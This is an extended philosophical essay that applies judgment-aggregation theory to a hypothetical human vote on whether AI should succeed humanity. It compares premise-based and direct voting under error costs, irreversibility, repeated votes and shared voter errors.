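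The condition that a procedure be unbiased matters a great deal here. Suppose N began with only a 10 per cent chance of being true. A two-to-one vote for it, by voters with a competence of 0.6, raises that to about 14 per cent, yet a premise vote would accept N. A biased rule that demanded more support for N would be right more often. Hartmann and Sprenger defend the condition by comparing it with anonymity. An anonymous procedure ignores who cast a vote, and an unbiased one ignores whether anyone would like the proposition to be true. They add that a procedure that used starting probabilities would belong to a more general theory about combining probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments. These are good reasons for a mathematician to set biased procedures aside, but a group that has strong evidence about a premise before it votes has less reason to do so.

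Hartmann and Sprenger found that the premise vote's advantage is often small, even within their class of procedures. They also think it may be hard to use in public bodies, where members may insist on voting on the decision itself and nobody can force the results to be consistent.

### Reasons that people can challenge

None of this shows that a group should care about being right for the right reasons, and Hartmann and Sprenger admit that sometimes it need not. They describe a city council that turns down a new harbour because it expects the harbour to be unprofitable but harmless. The council later learns that the harbour would have made money but badly damaged a nearby marine reserve. The council was wrong on both points, but its decision was correct, and that seems to be what matters.

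They think reasons matter more when other people can contest the decision or judge the decision-makers by it. A bad reason can then do harm even when the decision is correct. If an employer rejects an unsuitable applicant for a bad reason, the applicant can formally challenge the rejection, and the employer may have to repeat the process. If a journal's referee recommends rejecting a weak paper because of a supposed error in a sound argument, the editor may stop using that referee.

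In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) argues on more political grounds that a government's power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest what it does. To contest a decision, they need to know the reasons for it, be able to question them, and expect a fair hearing. A group that votes on the premises puts its reasons on record and acts on them, so critics can hold it to those reasons. Pettit calls such a group "conversable".

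The three voters in the original example would not be conversable if they voted directly. A supporter of succession who asked the group why it objected would find that a majority accepted each step of the argument, yet the group still rejected the conclusion. Pettit points out that the result of a direct vote depends partly on how far the majorities for the different premises overlap. That overlap is not a reason for or against anything, so nobody can answer it with an argument.

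The members could each explain their own vote, as judges do in separate opinions. Pettit replies that the group is the better target for criticism, because it continues when its members change and often has too many members to question one by one. He also thinks direct votes leave more room for prejudice and laziness. Under the conjunctive rule, for example, a voter who doubts that machines can be conscious can vote against succession without considering G or N.

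Pettit concedes, however, that a large electorate will rarely agree on which considerations are relevant, and that asking it to reason as a body would achieve little. The case for public reasons is therefore strongest for a committee, court or parliament, and weak for a national referendum on AI succession.

List sets out an opposing view, the "minimal liberal account", on which a group should decide only what to do and leave its members' reasons private. Citizens can agree that people have inalienable rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from. If the state adopted one official explanation, it would gain nothing and would alienate those who support the rights for other reasons. A group could agree to refuse succession in the same way. A religious believer and a secular humanist might both oppose succession, and neither would want the group to declare, by two votes to one,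 that human extinction does not rule it out.

### Is a reliable method enough?

Pettit also had to answer the objection that voting on the premises is less accurate. His calculations with Rabinowicz suggested that a direct vote finds the right conclusion more often, and that the premise vote does better only when the reasons have to be right as well. With two premises and three voters, each with an 8/9 chance of judging each premise correctly, the premise vote was right for the right reasons 93 per cent of the time and the direct vote 89 per cent. This result suited Pettit, because he saw understanding and knowledge as the purpose of group deliberation. On his view, someone who is right for the wrong reasons does not understand why the answer is right, and perhaps does not know that it is, and nobody recommends deliberation as a way to increase "serendipitous error". Bovens and Rabinowicz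 later showed that the premise vote usually wins on overall accuracy too.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, crediting the philosopher Peter Pagin, note that not everyone accepts this idea of knowledge. According to reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if it came from a reliable method. If direct voting is more reliable in some small group, then it may be the better source of knowledge there, whatever the members' reasons.

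Goldman's *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality* (2004) takes a reliabilist view of groups and puts truth ahead of the consistency that List and Pettit care about. In its example, a weather bureau employs two forecasters who are right 90 per cent of the time and three who are right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be right 87.7 per cent of the time, one of the better forecasters alone 90 per cent, and the best weighted vote 92.7 per cent. The bureau should use the weighted vote, because its job is to predict the weather. Someone who takes the same attitude to succession will ask only which procedure is right most often.

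But for a reliabilist who cares only about the share of right answers, a direct vote has to beat both a premise vote and automatic refusal. For three voters, each with a competence of 0.6, it does so only if each premise has a probability between about 0.64 and 0.70, and then by at most about one percentage point. If the premises are less probable than that, the reliabilist should prefer to refuse succession without a vote. Yet few people would say that a group that always refuses knows that succession is wrong.

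Most reliabilists think knowledge takes more than a reliable method. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* describes their view as also requiring an "anti-Gettier condition", named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people whose beliefs are well supported but true only by luck. A refusal is plausibly a case of such luck if it is correct only because the voters' mistakes happened to lead to the right answer. Hartmann and Sprenger draw on a related idea from Robert Nozick, that a method tracks the truth only if it would not have given its answer had that answer been false. A large direct vote at a competence of 0.6 fails this test because it would refuse succession even if succession were right.

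So the reliabilist reply supports direct voting less than it first seems to, but it does show that people can know something without having the correct reasons for it. If people can reliably tell that succession is wrong but cannot say which premise is false, a direct vote could still give them knowledge that it is wrong.

Goldman also argues that a sound method of combining opinions should treat a person's yes differently depending on whether it comes from direct observation, solid evidence or "sheer fantasy". Neither a premise vote nor a direct vote does this, so a majority can be right about C, G and N and still have poor grounds for each.

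### When voters refuse for reasons that clash

Grounds also matter when the members of a group agree on a conclusion but contradict one another about why. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, adapts a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Three detectives each have strong evidence about a missing painting, but each detective's evidence points to a different thief. Each concludes that somebody stole it, so the team believes there was a theft. Silva and Lackey think the team's belief is unjustified, because each detective's evidence implies that the other two have been misled. This problem would not arise if their separate evidence pointed to the same thief.

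The unanimous refusal in the original three-voter example looks similar. Each voter refuses because of a different premise, and the other two think that reason is mistaken. Whether this undermines the refusal depends on the voters' competence. If each premise had an even chance of being true before the vote, the combined votes still support refusing at a competence of 0.6, as the earlier calculation showed. At a competence of 0.9, the probability that all three premises are true is 0.9³, or 0.73, so the combined votes support succession. The disagreement over reasons therefore undermines the refusal most when the voters are well informed, as Silva's detectives are. A premise vote would reveal this disagreement, which a direct vote would hide.

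### Acceptances and refusals

Under the conjunctive rule, only refusals can be right for the wrong reasons, because neither procedure accepts succession unless majorities accept all three premises. (The compensatory rule is less tidy. A group could accept succession because it thinks extinction is not bad, when extinction is bad but a flourishing AI would make up for it.)

The practical arguments for correct reasons also apply mainly to decisions against succession. Hartmann and Sprenger worry that people will contest and revise decisions, and that decision-makers will lose their reputations. After human extinction, no voters would remain to contest the decision or judge those who made it. Pettit would hold the group accountable because it outlasts its members, but a group of humans that chooses succession ends when its members do.

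Public reasons can still help after the vote, before the decision is carried out. In the three-voter example, each premise passed by a single vote, so opponents who saw the results would need to change only one person's mind about one premise. How much time they had would depend on how humanity was to end. If people were to stop having children, the group could reconsider for as long as some people were still able to have them, but there might be no time at all if the AI were to kill everyone.

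A refusal leaves people alive to reopen the question, and they may well start from the reasons they gave before. Cariani quotes Gabriella Pigozzi's remark that the reasons for a court's verdict "will guide future decisions", and Pettit thinks a group's past judgments limit what it can consistently decide later. So even if a refusal is correct, a wrong reason for it can do harm much later.

Suppose that only G is false, so AI would be conscious but miserable. The group votes on the premises, rejects C, accepts G and N, and correctly refuses succession. Years later, new research convinces everyone that AI is conscious. If the group changes only its answer on C, it will then accept all three premises and must accept succession. Correcting one mistake will have moved it from a correct refusal to a wrong acceptance. If it had rejected G originally, the discovery about consciousness would not have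 changed its decision.

Small groups run a considerable risk of reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. When only G is false, three voters with a competence of 0.6 correctly refuse succession about 85 per cent of the time in a premise vote. In roughly a quarter of those refusals, they wrongly accept G and refuse succession only because they also wrongly reject C or N. With 101 voters, this happens in about one refusal in a thousand.

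A direct vote avoids the problem because it leaves no official answers on the premises for later voters to inherit. But it also gives people no way to tell which discoveries would justify another vote. A group that votes on the premises can still identify those discoveries and avoid most of the danger if it treats its earlier answers as provisional and votes again on all three premises whenever new evidence reopens one of them.

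## What changes if wrongly accepting succession is worse than wrongly refusing it?

The accuracy figures so far give equal weight to wrongly accepting succession and wrongly refusing it. Few people would consider these errors equally bad, since wrongful acceptance ends humanity and wrongful refusal leaves things as they are. Under the conjunctive rule, a premise vote accepts succession more often than a direct vote, both when succession is right and when it is wrong. The choice between the two voting methods therefore depends on how much worse wrongful acceptance is.

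### Putting a weight on wrongful acceptance

Alabert and Farré extend their two-premise comparison to cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. They call the chance of a wrongful acceptance the false positive rate and the chance of a wrongful refusal the false negative rate. The conclusion is false if either or both premises are false. To be cautious, they calculate the false positive rate for the most dangerous case, in which exactly one premise is false and a single mistaken majority is enough for a wrongful acceptance.

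They then choose a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for false positives, which leaves 1 − *w* for false negatives, and give each procedure the score

½ − [*w* × false positive rate + (1 − *w*) × false negative rate].

At a weight of 0.5, the two errors count equally. At 0.75, wrongly accepting succession counts three times as much as wrongly refusing it, and at 0.9 it counts nine times as much.

The premise vote's advantage at equal weights, described earlier, also holds under the same conditions when wrongful refusals weigh more. When wrongful acceptances weigh more, the premise vote keeps its advantage only if competence is above a threshold that depends on *w*. With three voters the threshold equals *w*, so if *w* is 0.9, competence must be above 0.9.

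With three voters and two premises, premise-based and conclusion-based voting disagree only when one voter accepts both premises and each of the others accepts a different one. Two voters then accept the second premise, so two have judged it correctly if it is true and only one has if it is false. With competence *p*, this pattern of votes is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as probable when both premises are true as when only the first is. At a competence of 0.9 this ratio is nine, which exactly balances a weight of 0.9 on wrongly accepting succession.

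With three premises, voters can disagree even if they all accept one of the premises, and a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a two-to-one vote. The threshold for three voters at a weight of 0.9 then falls slightly, to about 0.87.

Larger groups need less competence. The following figures from Alabert and Farré are for 11 voters and two premises.

| Competence | Correct acceptances: premise / direct | Wrongful acceptances: premise / direct | Premise vote is better if *w* is below |
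|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 57% / 17% | 19% / 3% | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 93% / 66% | 3% / 1% | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 99.9% / 99.1% | 0.03% / 0.02% | 0.98 |

At a competence of 0.6, the premise vote loses its advantage once a wrongful acceptance counts about 2.6 times as much as a wrongful refusal. At 0.9, it keeps the advantage until a wrongful acceptance counts about 64 times as much. Alabert and Farré suggest that a direct vote may suit criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, especially if the judges are not very competent.

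### Adding the odds that succession is right

The decision depends on how likely succession is to be wrong as well as on how bad each mistake would be. A group that thinks succession is almost certainly wrong has more reason to fear accepting it than a group that thinks the odds are even. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives a formula that includes both factors. The paper is about computer programs that sort cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and honest transactions, but the formula applies equally well to votes.

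Let *r* be the probability, before the vote, that succession is right. Let *A* be the cost of a wrongful acceptance and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal, each measured against the correct decision. If a procedure accepts succession with probability *T* when it is right and *F* when it is wrong, its expected cost is

*r* × (1 − *T*) × *R* + (1 − *r*) × *F* × *A*.

Suppose that switching from a direct vote to a premise vote raises *T* by *t* and *F* by *f*. The switch saves *r* × *t* × *R* in wrongful refusals and adds (1 − *r*) × *f* × *A* in wrongful acceptances. The premise vote is therefore better if and only if

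[(1 − *r*)/*r*] × (*A*/*R*) < *t*/*f*.

The left side, the cost-and-prior ratio, is the odds against succession multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept succession wrongly than to refuse it wrongly. The right side, the critical ratio, is the premise vote's increase in correct acceptances divided by its increase in wrongful ones.

In Alabert and Farré's score, *w*/(1 − *w*) serves as the cost-and-prior ratio. A weight of 0.9 makes this ratio nine. That could describe a group that gives succession an even chance of being right and thinks wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, or one that thinks the errors are equally bad but puts the odds at nine to one against succession being right.

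Suppose again that voters have a competence of 0.6 and that exactly one premise is false if succession is wrong. Applying the test to C, G and N with the acceptance rates calculated earlier, and the corresponding rates for 11 voters, gives these results.

| Voters | Gain in correct acceptances | Rise in wrongful acceptances | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 points | 9 points | 1.7 |
| 11 | 41 points | 14 points | 3.0 |
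| 101 | 94 points | 2 points | 47 |

If succession has an even chance of being right, three voters should prefer a direct vote when they consider wrongly accepting it more than 1.7 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. A group of 101 should prefer a premise vote unless it considers wrongly accepting succession more than 47 times as bad.

Assuming that only one premise is false is pessimistic about premise voting, which is less likely to accept succession if two or three are false. Suppose instead that each premise independently has an even chance of being true. Averaged over all the ways succession can be wrong, the critical ratios rise to about 2.3 for three voters, 5.1 for 11 and 107 for 101. But the odds against succession are now seven to one, so the group has to divide these ratios by seven to find how many times as bad as a wrongful refusal a wrongful acceptance can be before the direct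 vote becomes preferable. The results are about 0.3, 0.7 and 15. The two smaller groups should therefore vote directly even if the errors are equally bad, and the largest should vote on the premises unless a wrongful acceptance is more than about 15 times as bad.

*A* may depend on which premise is false. If C is false, humanity disappears and nothing conscious replaces it. If G is false, the successor suffers, perhaps on a vast scale, which could be much worse. If only N is false, the successor flourishes but does not make up for the loss of humanity. Bovens and Rabinowicz left open the effect of unequal stakes. In this model, a vote is equally likely to go wrong whichever single premise is false, so the group can use the average of the three values of *A*, weighted by the probability of each case. A small chance of an extremely miserable successor could account for most of that average.

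### When caution means not voting

If the cost-and-prior ratio is high enough, refusing succession without a vote is better than even the direct vote, because it is more cautious. Provost and Fawcett include this kind of option in their comparisons, as a program that never raises an alarm. They point out that people seldom know costs and probabilities precisely, so it helps to find the range over which each option is best. The ranges of the cost-and-prior ratio below assume a competence of 0.6 and exactly one false premise in the bad case.

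| Voters | Premise vote is best | Direct vote is best | Refusing without a vote is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 1.7 | 1.7 to 2.1 | above 2.1 |
| 11 | below 3.0 | 3.0 to 8.0 | above 8.0 |
| 101 | below 47 | above 47, but almost identical to refusing | only at extremely high ratios |

For three voters, the direct vote is best only within a narrow range. A group that rejects the premise vote because extinction is so serious will usually have reason to reject the direct vote too. If the group considers wrongly accepting succession ten times as bad as wrongly refusing it, and thinks succession is as likely to be right as wrong, it should not let three people of modest competence decide by either procedure.

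Even a unanimous vote may be too little evidence to justify accepting succession. If three voters with a competence of 0.6 all accept C, G and N, their votes are about 3.4 times as probable if all the premises are true as if only G is false, since (0.6/0.4)³ ≈ 3.4. That is less than a cost-and-prior ratio of nine, so at that ratio the group should still refuse succession. Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023) make the general point in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma* that the best decision can go against a unanimous vote when competence is very low and one of the errors is very serious.

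### Why large electorates weaken the case for a direct vote

The direct vote's tendency to refuse succession is useful only when the premise vote would wrongly accept it, which rarely happens in a large electorate that meets Condorcet's assumptions. With 101 voters and a competence of 0.6, a direct vote removes a 2 per cent risk of wrongful acceptance, but also a 94 per cent chance of accepting succession when succession is right.

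In large groups the direct vote accepts succession so rarely that the critical ratio is close to *M*/(1 − *M*), where *M* is again the chance that a majority judges one premise correctly. As the group grows, 1 − *M* shrinks exponentially, so the ratio grows without limit. With 1,001 voters it is more than ten billion. Someone who thought succession had an even chance of being right could consider wrongly accepting it a billion times as bad as wrongly refusing it and still prefer the premise vote.

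A figure like that is unreliable in practice because it assumes that each additional voter judges independently, and errors shared by many voters would lower it sharply. But it shows that the severity of extinction cannot by itself justify a direct vote. A defender of direct voting also has to argue that a large majority could easily be wrong about a premise.

The critical ratio is also an average over all the ways the votes might fall, and is useful for choosing a procedure before the vote. Once the votes are in, their margins matter more. If each premise passes by 51 votes to 50, that result is only 1.5 times as probable when all the premises are true as when exactly one is false. Three unanimous voters would provide much stronger evidence. A group that fears wrongful acceptance therefore has reason to worry about narrow majorities on the premises, even if the group is large, and could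 require more than a bare majority.

Alabert and colleagues reach a related result for two premises. They look for the best rule among those that treat the premises alike and never switch from accepting to refusing when a voter becomes more favourable to a premise. The premise-based procedure can be the best of these only if competence is at least *w*, however many voters there are. When competence is lower, a bare majority for each premise is too little evidence to accept the conclusion.

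The conclusion-based procedure is never the best of these rules, though it can beat the premise-based one. In one group of three voters, two accept both premises and the third accepts neither. In another, one voter accepts both premises, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each premise passes by two votes to one in both groups, so under the model's assumptions the votes provide the same evidence. Yet a direct vote on the conclusion accepts it in the first group and rejects it in the second. However bad each kind of error is, it cannot be right to treat the two groups differently.

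### A decision that nobody can reverse

A group that refuses succession can change its mind later, but after extinction nobody is left to do so. Opponents of succession can reasonably argue that this makes wrongly accepting it worse than wrongly refusing it, even for people who would otherwise consider the two errors equally serious.

In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) considered this asymmetry using another version of the harbour example. The town would have to keep a harbour that the council was wrong to build, but it could correct a wrongful refusal later. They gave a correct decision a value of 1, a wrongful refusal 0, and a wrongful acceptance −0.5 in one test and −1 in another. With 11 voters, a competence of 0.7 and two premises that each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the premise vote had the highest expected value in both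 tests. They concluded that there was no need to give more weight to the members' views on the conclusion, even if a wrongful acceptance was significantly worse than a wrongful refusal.

The premise vote's advantage holds only for mild penalties. In these tests, a wrongful acceptance counted as one and a half times or twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, with both measured against a correct decision. With the same voters and premises, the direct vote would do better than the premise vote once a wrongful acceptance was about seven and a half times as bad. Many people would set the ratio far higher than that if a wrongful acceptance meant human extinction.

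Irreversibility can make wrongful acceptance much worse than wrongful refusal, even if the two would be equally bad when permanent. Suppose a flourishing successor would last for an extremely long time, and waiting ten years to create it would lose only a thousandth of its value. If the group is sure to correct a wrongful refusal after ten years, that refusal does a thousandth of the harm of a permanent one. A wrongful acceptance, which is permanent, is then a thousand times as bad. If succession has an even chance of being right, the cost-and-prior ratio is 1,000, far above the critical ratio of 47 for 101 voters.

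The argument is weaker if humanity would end by people no longer having children, because a wrongful acceptance would not be final immediately.

### The cost of refusing for ever

Supporters of succession can reply that a refusal is temporary only if the group can accept succession later. If 101 people with a competence of 0.6 vote directly every ten years, they will go on refusing indefinitely, even if succession is right and they regard each refusal as a short delay.

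The difference is large in smaller groups too. If succession is right and each vote is independent of the last, 11 voters with a competence of 0.6 need about two premise votes on average to accept it, but about 59 direct votes. With three voters, the averages are about four and eight. So the argument that refusal does little harm because people can revisit it is stronger for the premise vote than for the direct vote, unless voters become much more competent between votes.

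A refusal can also become permanent because the opportunity disappears. Humanity might die out from some other cause before it built a successor, or lose the ability to build one. If succession would have been right, the last refusal before that happened would have meant losing everything the successor could have offered. If only total happiness matters, that loss might be enormous, and wrongly refusing could even be the worse error.

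Group members may therefore disagree about the weight as deeply as they disagree about succession. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be an irreplaceable loss will set *w* near 1, while someone who cares most about vast numbers of happy AIs may set it below one half. Even people who accept N may disagree about how bad it would be to lose humanity and get nothing in return. Alabert and colleagues have the group fix the weight before it votes. Otherwise members could choose the weight that gave them the answer they wanted.

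### How repeated votes add up

Voting again after a refusal reduces the risk that a wrongful refusal becomes permanent, but it increases the risk of a wrongful acceptance. Each new vote gives supporters of succession another chance to win, and a single acceptance ends the voting once people carry it out.

If succession is wrong and each vote independently has a probability *F* of accepting it, the chance of at least one acceptance in *k* votes is

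1 − (1 − *F*)ᵏ.

If 101 people with a competence of 0.6 vote on the premises and exactly one premise is false, the risk of wrongly accepting succession at least once is 2 per cent in one vote, 18 per cent over ten votes and more than half by the 35th. The same formula, with *T* in place of *F*, gives the chance of accepting succession at least once if it is right.

| Chance of at least one acceptance in ten votes | All three premises true | Exactly one premise false |
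|---|---|---|
| Premise vote, 3 voters | 96% | 80% |
| Direct vote, 3 voters | 72% | 44% |
| Premise vote, 11 voters | over 99% | 78% |
| Direct vote, 11 voters | 16% | 2% |
| Premise vote, 101 voters | near 100% | 18% |
| Direct vote, 101 voters | near 0 | near 0 |

We can apply the same test to the whole series by treating the ten votes as one procedure that accepts succession if any of them does. For simplicity, we ignore losses from delay. The critical ratio falls from 47 to about 5.5 for 101 voters, and from 1.7 to about 0.7 for three. A group of three that thinks succession is as likely to be right as wrong should therefore prefer a series of direct votes even if the two errors are equally bad. Someone who accepts a premise vote because its risk of error is small should ask how many such votes there will be.

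The risk grows this quickly only if each vote is independent of the earlier ones, for instance because new people form their own opinions independently. If the same people voted again without changing their minds, they would get the same result, so the repeat vote would neither add risk nor correct mistakes. Real votes would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

New evidence makes another vote much more worthwhile. If research raised the competence of 101 voters from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance that any of ten premise votes would wrongly accept succession with one premise false would be less than 1 in 7,000, and the votes would almost certainly accept succession if it were right. A group that fears an irreversible mistake therefore has reason to vote again only once people understand the premises better, rather than at fixed intervals.

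Repeating the vote can also make the group more cautious, because a vote to accept succession does not have to take effect immediately. Suppose the group carries out succession only if two premise votes both approve it. With 101 new voters each time and a competence of 0.6, it would accept succession 88 per cent of the time when all the premises were true and about once in 2,500 times when exactly one was false. The critical ratio against a direct vote would rise from 47 to about 2,200. But the second vote would have to provide independent evidence. If the first electorate just confirmed its own decision, the risk of error would be the same as with one vote.

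## What if voters misjudge one premise or share the same errors?

The accuracy figures so far are based on three assumptions: voters do better than chance on every premise, they make mistakes independently of one another, and a voter who is right about one premise is no more likely to be right about the next. All three could fail in a vote on succession. If they do, the premise vote can become dangerous, and the direct vote can lose either its caution or its tendency to reject succession regardless of the facts.

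### A premise that most voters get wrong

Suppose AI would not be conscious, so C is false, while G and N are true. Voters have a competence of 0.6 on G and N but only 0.45 on C, perhaps because fluent conversation makes a machine seem to have feelings. In a large electorate, about 55 per cent will accept C and about 60 per cent will accept each of the others. All three premises pass, and the premise vote wrongly accepts succession. In a direct vote, each person accepts succession with probability 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.198, so about 20 per cent vote for it and the group correctly refuses.

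| Chance of wrongly accepting succession | Premise vote | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 24% | 10% |
| 11 voters | 36% | 1% |
| 101 voters | 81% | near 0 |
| 1,001 voters | over 99% | near 0 |

Adding voters makes the premise vote worse because voters are more likely to be wrong than right about C, and by Condorcet's theorem the majority of a larger group is then more likely to be wrong. The voters' average competence across the three premises is 0.55, but each premise needs its own majority, so their accuracy on G and N doesn't offset their errors on C.

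Bovens and Rabinowicz noted, however, that Condorcet's conclusion about large groups can hold even if some voters are poor judges, provided that average competence across voters on the question is above one half. If a fifth of the electorate had studied machine consciousness and had a competence of 0.8 on C, while the rest stayed at 0.45, the average would be 0.52, and a large enough electorate would get C right in a premise vote.

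Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks people can easily do worse than a coin flip. Their views are more or less systematic, and if the system is bad they can be wrong nearly every time, as voters in a racist society might be on questions about race. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) goes further and argues that, without particular evidence that voters are competent, the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold.

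The direct vote's caution can lead to the wrong decision if all three premises are true, including C, that AI would be conscious. The result depends on why voters misjudged C, since, as Alabert and Farré point out, a voter's competence on a premise may differ according to whether the premise is true. If voters lean towards seeing minds in machines, 55 per cent of them will accept C whatever the facts are, so their competence is 0.45 when C is false and 0.55 when it is true. The votes are then the same as before. A large premise vote accepts succession, this time correctly, and the direct vote wrongly refuses it, again with 20 per cent in favour.

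Competence on C might instead be 0.45 in both cases, perhaps because voters have a mistaken theory of which machines are conscious. Only 45 per cent would then accept C when it is true, so a majority would reject it and both procedures would give the wrong result, a decision against succession.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) defines competence separately for each issue and requires voters to do better than chance whatever the true situation is. This excludes voters with a constant lean. Those who lean towards yes, for example, do better than chance only when yes is the right answer.

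With such a lean, whether AI is conscious does not affect how likely either procedure is to accept succession. The premise vote is more likely than the direct vote to accept it, by the same amount whether C is true or false. In the cost test, the critical ratio for 101 voters therefore falls from 47 to 1. If C is the only premise in doubt and is as likely to be true as false, the group should vote directly if it considers wrongful acceptance even slightly worse than wrongful refusal.

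A bias towards accepting C does this damage only when C is the only false premise. If G is also false and voters judge it well, a large electorate voting on the premises still rejects succession. A bias against C does harm when all the premises are true. If most voters cannot believe in machine minds, succession loses under both procedures, however well they judge G and N.

When all three premises are true, a large direct vote accepts succession only if the three competences multiplied together exceed one half. Even a mild weakness on one premise therefore requires much higher competence on the others. If competence on C is 0.55, voters need about 0.95 on each of the other two.

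### When the same people are right about everything

Real voters differ in general ability, and this alone makes those who are right about one premise more likely to be right about another. Suppose half the voters have a competence of 0.9 on every premise and the other half 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so a large premise vote works as before. But when all three premises are true, the proportion of voters who accept them all rises from 21.6 to 37.8 per cent, because the more able voters tend to get all three right. When only C is false, the proportion who wrongly accept succession falls from 14.4 to 7.2 per cent. More voters reach the right conclusion in both cases, but the direct vote would still reject succession when succession is right.

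List describes the limiting case for two premises, in which each person is right about both or wrong about both. The same reasoning works for three. Each voter is then right about all three premises or wrong about all three, so the larger group decides every vote, including the one on succession, and the two procedures always agree. If all three premises are true, 101 voters with a competence of 0.6 accept succession about 98 per cent of the time under either procedure. Without the link between premises, they would almost never accept it in a direct vote.

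List adds that a voter who is either right about every premise or wrong about every premise is as competent on the conclusion as on each premise. This holds when the premises are all true or all false. When some are true and others false, no such voter accepts succession, because those who are right reject the false premises and those who are wrong reject the true ones.

Such voters are hard to imagine, since their mistakes would have to lead them to accept false premises and reject true ones. Enthusiasm for AI is a more natural link between judgements on the premises. Suppose only C is false, and the 40 per cent who wrongly accept it are all enthusiasts who also accept G and N. The procedures again agree, because succession has exactly as much support as C. Suppose also that when all the premises are true, the same 60 per cent accept all of them. Under either procedure, a group of three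 then accepts succession 65 per cent of the time if it is right and 35 per cent if only C is false. Without the link, the figures were 27 and 15 per cent for the premise vote and 12 and 6 per cent for the direct vote. With it, the direct vote is no longer more cautious than the premise vote.

Partial links between a voter's judgements of different premises may change the result very little. Suppose all the premises are true and each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right about any one of them. Some voters are right about all the premises or none, and the rest judge each premise separately. A large direct vote then accepts succession only if the all-or-none voters make up at least 74 per cent of the electorate.

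The wording of the premises can create links too. Alabert and Farré observe that in the breach of contract example, a judge who finds no contract should also find no breach. On that reading, no judge could vote as Judge 2 did, finding a breach without a contract, and the two procedures would always give the same result. The same would apply to G if it were a plain claim that AI will be happy rather than a conditional, because anyone who denied that AI would be conscious would also have to deny that it would be happy.

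### Errors that everybody shares

Voters who cast secret ballots and never speak to one another can still make the same errors because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually share evidence, concepts and methods. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) makes this point about courts. In practice, jurors all see the same body of evidence, whereas Condorcet's independence assumption would hold if they had nothing in common except the fact of guilt or innocence. If a lying witness is convincing, a larger jury contains more people who believe the witness.

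Voters would probably judge C from the same few machines and the same few tests. Repeating a test can provide fresh evidence, but according to the encyclopedia, repeated tests can also share a flaw, as when something about a patient's body makes every test for a virus unreliable. Similarly, every test of machine consciousness might rely on behaviour that a machine could learn from human text without feeling anything.

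Suppose that only C is false, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that every voter mistakes the non-conscious AI for a conscious one. Otherwise, voters judge C independently with a competence of 0.6. They always judge G and N this way.

| Chance that a premise vote wrongly accepts succession | Independent errors | 10% chance of a shared error on C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 14.8% | 17.5% |
| 11 voters | 14.0% | 18.3% |
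| 101 voters | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| 1,001 voters | near 0 | 10.0% |

Adding voters can remove the errors that people make separately, but it cannot reduce the risk below 10 per cent. A second premise vote does not help much either. If the group required approval in two votes, each with 101 new voters, and the same illusion misled both electorates, the risk would fall only to about 9 per cent. It was about one in 2,500 with independent errors.

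These voters still look competent because, averaged over all cases, they are right about a false C 54 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6). The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions. Voters seem better than chance when we average over good and bad evidence, but their errors are then not independent. Their errors may be independent if we take the evidence as given, but voters are then worse than chance whenever that evidence is misleading.

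Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, on which large crowds can be wrong but do better than small groups. The theorem holds even if evidence sometimes misleads voters, provided that their competence exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls below one half by that margin. Accuracy then rises with group size towards a ceiling set by how often the evidence is misleading. The illusion about C is too extreme to meet this condition, since nothing balances the cases in which everyone is wrong, but it creates the same kind of ceiling, so a group of any size recognises a false C at most 90 per cent of the time.

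An error shared by only some voters can make the majority wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports an older result that a single highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy no matter how large the group becomes. Suppose some voters copy a famous scientist's view of C and the others have a competence of 0.6. If more than a sixth copy and the scientist is wrong, fewer than half of a large electorate will be right, since five sixths of 0.6 is one half. The majority is then right about C only when the scientist is. Voters who ask the same chatbot about C could have the same problem.

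In a direct vote, an illusion about C does not by itself produce a majority for succession. If everyone accepts C, a voter accepts succession whenever they accept both G and N, which happens with probability 0.36 at a competence of 0.6 and 0.49 at a competence of 0.7. Both figures are below one half, so a large enough electorate would still reject succession. But 0.49 is so close to one half that the electorate would have to be huge to make rejection reliable. At a competence of 0.7, when everyone shares the illusion, 101 voters would wrongly accept succession 42 per cent of the time and 1,001 voters 26 per cent of the time.

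At a competence of 0.75 on G and N, the probability is 0.5625, so a large direct vote accepts succession in all of these cases and is no safer than a premise vote. Voters who judge the two true premises better are more dangerous here, because fewer of them reject succession by mistakenly rejecting G or N.

If competence on C is also 0.75 when there is no illusion, something worse happens. When all three premises are true, a voter accepts them all with probability 0.42, so a large direct vote refuses succession. It refuses when voters see that C is false, too. It accepts only when everyone has mistaken a non-conscious AI for a conscious one, which is the one case where it should certainly have refused. (A conscious AI might also convince everyone, and then the direct vote would accept correctly.)

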